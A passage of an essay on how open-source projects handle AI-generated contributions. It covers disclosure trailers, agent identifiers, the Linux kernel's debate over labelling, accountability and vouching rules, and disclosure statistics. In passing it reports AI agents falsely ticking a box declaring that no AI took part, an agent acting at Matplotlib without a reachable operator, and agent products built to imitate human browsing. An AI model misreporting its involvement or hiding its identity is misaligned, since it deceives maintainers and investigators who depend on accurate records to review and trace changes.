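| Someone investigating an incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company that made the model | Yes | Yes, to the exact version | Only to close an account | Yes |
| A researcher | Yes | Yes | No | Useful but seldom available |

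A maintainer needs to know how carefully to read a change and whom to ask about it. Two kernel maintainers quoted in a July 2026 mailing-list reply use disclosure to decide how to review a patch, and one of them also uses it to set the patch's priority. Neither needs the model's name for that, and the amount of help matters more. A developer quoted by Pinchart (2026) wanted contributors to say whether a model had translated the commit message or had done "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

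An investigator needs all four facts. Suppose the merged fix takes an empty settings file to mean a new installation and deletes the user's saved data. Suppose also that the same account has sent similar changes to 30 other projects. The investigator has to find the operator to stop the agent. The instructions would help show whether the operator wanted the damage or had only asked for fixes to popular programs. Knowing the system would let the investigator check whether other people's agents make the same mistake.

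A model developer mostly wants to reproduce what went wrong. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI had taken part. To correct that behavior, the developer would need the model's version, the agent program and the instructions, but not the operator's name. If the change didn't name the model, a maintainer who noticed the false declaration wouldn't know which developer to tell.

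Researchers need consistent records of AI use across thousands of contributions. They don't need contributors' names, and most would rather not store them.

Because maintainers write the rules, they mostly ask for information that they need themselves. Removing the model's name from a commit trailer barely affects a reviewer, but it deprives investigators, developers and researchers of a fact that they can't easily recover.

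### Identifiers for agents

Proposals for making agents traceable are older than the current wave of agents in open source. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defined visibility as information about who uses agents and where, why and how they use them. It assessed three ways to provide this information. An agent identifier marks an action as an agent's and can help trace it to the system and the operator. An activity log records what the agent received and did. Real-time monitoring lets a company watch an agent as it works and step in.

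*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each running instance of a system its own identifier, just as each aircraft has a registration as well as a model number. Part of the motivation was that an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and someone who wants a malfunctioning system shut down may not know whom to contact. Both problems later arose at Matplotlib.

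In 2025, two papers addressed how such identifiers could work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argued for shared systems outside the agent that would, among other things, link its actions to a user or company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapted the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. In this design, one credential identifies the person, another describes the agent, and a third records that the person authorised the agent and within what limits.

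For the settings-file fix, the operator might first prove their identity once to a service that issues credentials. The agent would attach its credentials to the pull request, and GitHub would check them. The maintainer would see that an agent sent the request and that the service has a record of who runs it, perhaps without seeing the name. If the agent later caused harm, an investigator could ask the service for the operator's identity. Under such a system, MJ Rathbun's operator could have stayed anonymous to the public while investigators could still identify them.

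Agents are still far from this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 leading agents, found no established standard for how agents should behave on the web. It also found that developers had designed some of these products to imitate human browsing.

Operators can also leave off identifiers, as they can trailers, and a request without an identifier looks like a person's. A project could prevent this by requiring human contributors to prove that they are human. But people who contribute under a pseudonym would then have to identify themselves to somebody, and some have good reasons not to. *Visibility into AI Agents* itself discusses the risks to privacy and the power that such measures could give to whoever runs them. A project with a ban would use an identifier mainly to reject the agent, so an operator who wanted a merge would have no reason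 to attach one.

### What hidden use does to research data

Researchers usually compare AI-made contributions with human ones, and hidden AI use puts some contributions in the wrong group. In the AIDev collection, 334 of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human (5%) disclosed an agent's help in their own text. Ghaleb counted only marks specific to AI. Including ordinary "Co-authored-by" and sign-off lines, which people use for each other, would have roughly tripled the figure.

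Ghaleb also read the 40 "human" requests that the AgenTag detector rated most likely to be AI-made. Fourteen disclosed AI use. Another 16 had the structured descriptions and commit style typical of agents. The remaining ten were inconclusive, because a reader can't confirm that an agent made a request if the agent left no marks on it.

The effect on a study depends on the share of "human" requests that are really AI-made. Call that share c. If the mislabelled requests are typical of agents' work, the study will measure only (1 − c) of the true difference between the groups. Suppose 10% of human requests and 20% of AI-made ones contain a bug:

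| AI-made share of the "human" group | Bug rate in the "human" group | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| 5% | 10.5% | 9.5 points |
| 40% | 14% | 6 points |

An error of half a point is small enough to ignore in most studies. But AIDev's data ends in July 2025, and agents have become far more common since then. A dataset built the same way today would probably contain many more mislabelled requests.

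Selective hiding is worse because it can push the error in either direction. If people disclose an agent's routine work but hide the changes they have polished, some of the best AI-written contributions will be counted as human, and a study will exaggerate how much worse AI-written code is. If people mostly hide careless work, agents will look better than they are. A larger sample doesn't fix either problem. Projects that want to base a ban on the quality of AI-written code therefore depend on data that bans could distort by leading skilled users to hide their tools.

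### A name or a label

Supporters of bans can reply that labels are not worth giving up a ban for. MJ Rathbun's label was accurate, but Shambaugh could not learn from it who could stop the agent. When a change breaks something, maintainers need a person who understands the change and will answer their questions. If contributors obey a ban, every change has such a person, and nobody has to recover missing instructions or identify an unknown model, because no agent took part.

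This is a serious argument, and it explains why Cro can defend Zig's ban without claiming that maintainers catch everyone who breaks it. A named person is also more useful than a label for most everyday repairs, because someone who remembers why they changed a line can save the maintainers hours, whatever tools they used.

When somebody breaks the ban, an accident can become harder to investigate. An honest user of an agent can hand over its log, which may contain the instructions, the model's version and every command the agent ran. A contributor who denied using an agent can't do that without admitting the lie, so although the maintainers still have a name, the person behind it has a reason not to cooperate.

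A project can also require a named person to be responsible for each contribution without banning AI. The Linux kernel documentation requires a human to take responsibility for every AI-assisted change and asks for the change to be labeled. But a name is useful only to the extent that someone has verified it. The contributor who planted the backdoor in xz had a name and more than two years of friendly correspondence, but these helped little in finding out who was responsible.

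### How the Linux kernel's label wore away

The kernel's rule came out of the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of its senior developers. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, wrote it up, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the rule came without a commitment to enforce it. Few contributors may have known about it at first. At the end of March, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, pointed out that the main guide to submitting patches didn't mention the requirement and proposed a short addition.

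By July some maintainers, including Brauner, wanted to drop disclosure altogether. Brauner argued that most people outside the core group didn't disclose. As a compromise, Brauner's patch removed only the model names from the trailer, which still warned reviewers to take care.

Leaving out the model's name had a practical justification, because some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public, as Theodore Tso noted (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026). Anthropic's undercover mode dealt with this problem by removing every mention of AI. A trailer that reads only "LLM" would have protected the codename and still shown maintainers that a model took part.

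But the shorter trailer left out what reviewers most wanted to know, which was how the model had been used. Hildenbrand (2026) complained that reviewers couldn't tell from a patch without the trailer whether or how its sender had used a model, and that even with the trailer they couldn't tell how. In the discussion of Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a version that lists the model's jobs, such as "[design, codegen, tests]", and reported that agents easily learn to add it themselves. Corbet worried that even when contributors disclosed AI use, the kernel's history might not record it, because at least one maintainer was already stripping the trailers from patches before applying them.

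The rule was also vague about when it applied. In another July reply, one person asked how much AI help required a trailer, and contrasted a patch that a model wrote from a single prompt with one that a model wrote and a person reviewed carefully. Nobody could enforce the rule either. A developer in the same debate said that a contributor can deny using AI and "there is no definite proof", however obvious the signs. The developer thought this had probably happened in the kernel's memory-management code.

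Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, defended the trailer. In remarks quoted in a later reply, he said it was useful for many patches in his areas of the kernel. He added that he could ask a contributor who seemed to have left it out, and that if they lied, "that's on them".

In October, Levin, who had written the rule, proposed removing it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the development of Linux 7.3 had the trailer, though developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the trailer out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Pinchart objected that clear expectations matter even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that the project would not make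 rules against particular tools and that developers' understanding of their code is what counts. The change had wide support by 16 October but was not yet part of the kernel.

The kernel never banned AI, so a ban can't explain why people left the trailer out. This is a problem for critics who expect disclosure to recover once bans are lifted. Some contributors may have feared harsher reviews, and many had never heard of the rule. Although the project welcomed AI-written code, several of its leading maintainers considered the label too unreliable to keep.

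LPAR objects that without the trailer, nobody will readily be able to tell whether a model introduced a defect. Nobody could tell reliably before either, because so many trailers were missing. But an investigator who suspected a particular kind of mistake could have started with the roughly 1,850 commits that had one.

Contributors are still supposed to disclose their tools. A separate kernel document on generated content requests this, as a July reply pointed out, and Linuxiac reports that the document would not change. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, has a similar arrangement. It requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids trailers that credit a model, according to an LWN report that Pinchart quotes. Reviewers in both projects can get this information when they need it, but it may not be available to people who study the code years later.

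### Making a person answer

Accountability rules allow AI tools but are meant to ensure that a named person is responsible for each contribution. Yang and colleagues place these rules between outright bans and having no special rules for AI.

LLVM, a set of tools on which many compilers depend, adopted its *AI Tool Use Policy* in January 2026. The policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. They should label contributions that contain a substantial amount of generated material. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without a human's approval.

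The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has a comparable rule for its own software. Contributors must understand the code they submit, write the comments and documentation themselves, and disclose their use of language models. EFF considered a blanket ban impractical because so many people use these tools. Its main worry was that reviewers end up rewriting code that its contributors don't understand.

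A maintainer can apply such a rule by talking to the contributor. If the person who sent the settings-file fix can't explain why an empty file should produce the default settings, the maintainer can close the request without working out who or what wrote the code. Contributors who used AI can say so without penalty if they understand the code.

The rule fails when contributors also use a chatbot to answer questions, as Zig's maintainers found. Those answers were often wrong, which revealed that the contributors had used one. As models improve, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that the contributor understood the work. Requiring people to write their own descriptions also makes research harder, because detectors such as AgenTag rely mostly on that text and would miss many fixes made by agents, even if nobody meant to deceive.

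The kernel documentation requires anyone who uses an AI assistant to fix a bug to state explicitly if they could not build or test the fix, or could not produce an example that triggers the bug. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A reviewer can check a claim that a test passes by running the test, even if the contributor was not honest about which tools they used.

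### Controlling who gets in

Ghostty's maintainers check new contributors before any code arrives. A newcomer describes in their own words the change they want to make, and a maintainer who is satisfied vouches for them. The project automatically closes pull requests from people no one has vouched for. It also requires contributors to disclose AI use, but the vouching system works even if they don't.

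A voucher means that somebody other maintainers trust considered this person worth reviewing. It doesn't establish what tools the person uses, or who they are outside GitHub. An operator willing to write one sincere paragraph could get a voucher and then hand the account to an agent. The requirement is a greater burden for shy beginners and people with little English, who may find writing the paragraph harder than making the fix.

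GitHub's own controls are blunter. For years, projects have been able to restrict activity for between a day and six months, shutting out new accounts, everyone who hasn't contributed before, or everyone without write access. Newer settings let projects turn off pull requests or cap how many an outsider can have open. Organisers of community events have tried caps too. In 2026, unitaryHACK, an annual quantum software event, limited each participant to four open pull requests to reduce AI slop.

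Capping contributions or closing a project to outsiders reveals nothing about agents, but it doesn't penalize disclosure either. A cap, for example, counts contributions from disclosed and hidden agents equally. An operator can get around a cap by opening more accounts, which spreads one agent's work across several names and makes it harder to trace.

A separate queue for labelled agents would do the most to reward disclosure. The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers got many agents to label themselves by falsely promising one. A real one might send labelled requests through automatic tests and an AI reviewer first, then have a person read whatever passes. Even if labelled requests had only half the usual chance of being merged, operators would have much less reason to hide their agents than they do under a ban.

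The queue would work only if someone kept reading it. Agents can submit requests faster than volunteers can review them, and if labelled requests sat there for months, operators would soon stop using the label. The project would therefore also need to cap the queue, and maintainers would have to give it some of the time they would otherwise spend on human contributors.

| Rule | What it reveals | What it rewards | How it fails |
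|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A person who claims to have written the change | Writing by hand, or hiding AI use well | Those who break it have a reason to keep lying |
| Disclosure trailer | That AI took part, and sometimes which system | Little, unless reviewers use it to help the contributor | People forget it, leave it out or strip it |
| Accountability rule | Whether somebody can explain the change | Understanding the code | A chatbot supplies the explanation |
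| Vouching | That a trusted person accepts the contributor | Patience and a good introduction | An agent uses a vouched account, or beginners give up |
| Separate queue | Which requests agents sent | Labelling an agent | Nobody reads the queue |
| Cap or closed project | Nothing about AI | Choosing one's requests carefully, under a cap | Operators open more accounts, or newcomers can't get in |

None of these rules has a long record. In Yang and colleagues' sample, the median repository adopted its AI policy in November 2025.

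The rules also work better together than they appear to in the table. An accountability rule gives maintainers a person to ask, and a trailer lets them find that person's other AI-assisted changes if the answers are bad. The two together still don't show maintainers the agent's instructions. A project could ask contributors to keep the agent's log for a year and produce it if something goes wrong, which would be less intrusive than publishing every prompt. A contributor who had already disclosed the agent could easily agree to this.

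### Whether people disclose when asked

The kernel's 10% is high compared with other projects. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) searched for disclosures in 11 quantum-computing projects and eight mainstream scientific Python projects. The search covered commit attribution lines and pull request text from January to September 2026. It excluded template text so that a project's standard question about AI would not count as a disclosure.

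| | Median quantum project | Median mainstream project |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that disclosed AI | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Commits that disclosed AI | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Projects whose template asks about AI | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

These rates are lower bounds on AI use, because the search could not distinguish undisclosed agent use from code written by hand. The commit figures also leave out disclosures made in ordinary prose.

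The true rates are probably much higher. In a survey of the quantum software community by the same group, 715 of the 917 people who answered the question (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts people instead of pull requests, includes uses such as reading papers, and covers many people who may never have contributed to the 11 projects. Even so, it is hard to believe that AI helped with only about one in 230 pull requests.

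The mainstream projects all ask about AI, and their median disclosure rate is more than ten times that of the quantum projects. Asking may not explain the difference, because the two groups differ in many other ways, and Li and colleagues found more variation within each group than between them. Even where projects asked, disclosure was far from complete. If AI helped with just a quarter of the pull requests in the median mainstream project, fewer than one in five of those AI-assisted requests disclosed it.

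One person can also determine a project's disclosure rate. In one of the 19 projects, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but one maintainer had written 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. Readers could learn almost nothing from that rate about how the project's other contributors work.

How a project asks contributors about AI use probably affects whether they disclose it. When the ICLR conference made its question about AI compulsory, every paper in the sample that Leysen and colleagues checked reported some use. A line in a contribution guide is much easier to miss, and the kernel's rule was in a document that many contributors never opened. But an agent may answer a compulsory question on a pull request, and agents sometimes tick the wrong box. Li and colleagues suggest having software automatically record the AI tools' names and versions where possible, so that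 people can investigate tool-related problems later. They would still have maintainers judge each contribution on its quality and the evidence that it works.

That is close to the detailed label that the kernel project gave up, and few people in open source seem to demand it. Li and colleagues also surveyed participants in unitaryHACK, and only one of the nine maintainers and one of the 16 contributors who wrote comments raised disclosure. Four of the maintainers raised human oversight and three raised the burden of review. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the kernel debate, where maintainers cared about how to review a patch and hardly anyone mentioned that an investigator might need the model's name two years later.

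### Labelling laws

The law doesn't fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It doesn't mention source code, which is arguably text. But the Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, and the duty to mark output falls on the company that provides the system, not on the contributor who submits the code. People who publish AI-generated text have to disclose it only when the text informs the public on matters of public interest, so they wouldn't have to disclose a fix for an empty settings file.

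Another part of the Act, more relevant to maintainers, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. On its face, this would cover an agent that answers a reviewer's questions from an ordinary-looking account, but it wouldn't require disclosing who runs the agent.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The state's older law on bots applies only when someone uses an undisclosed bot to sell something or influence a vote.
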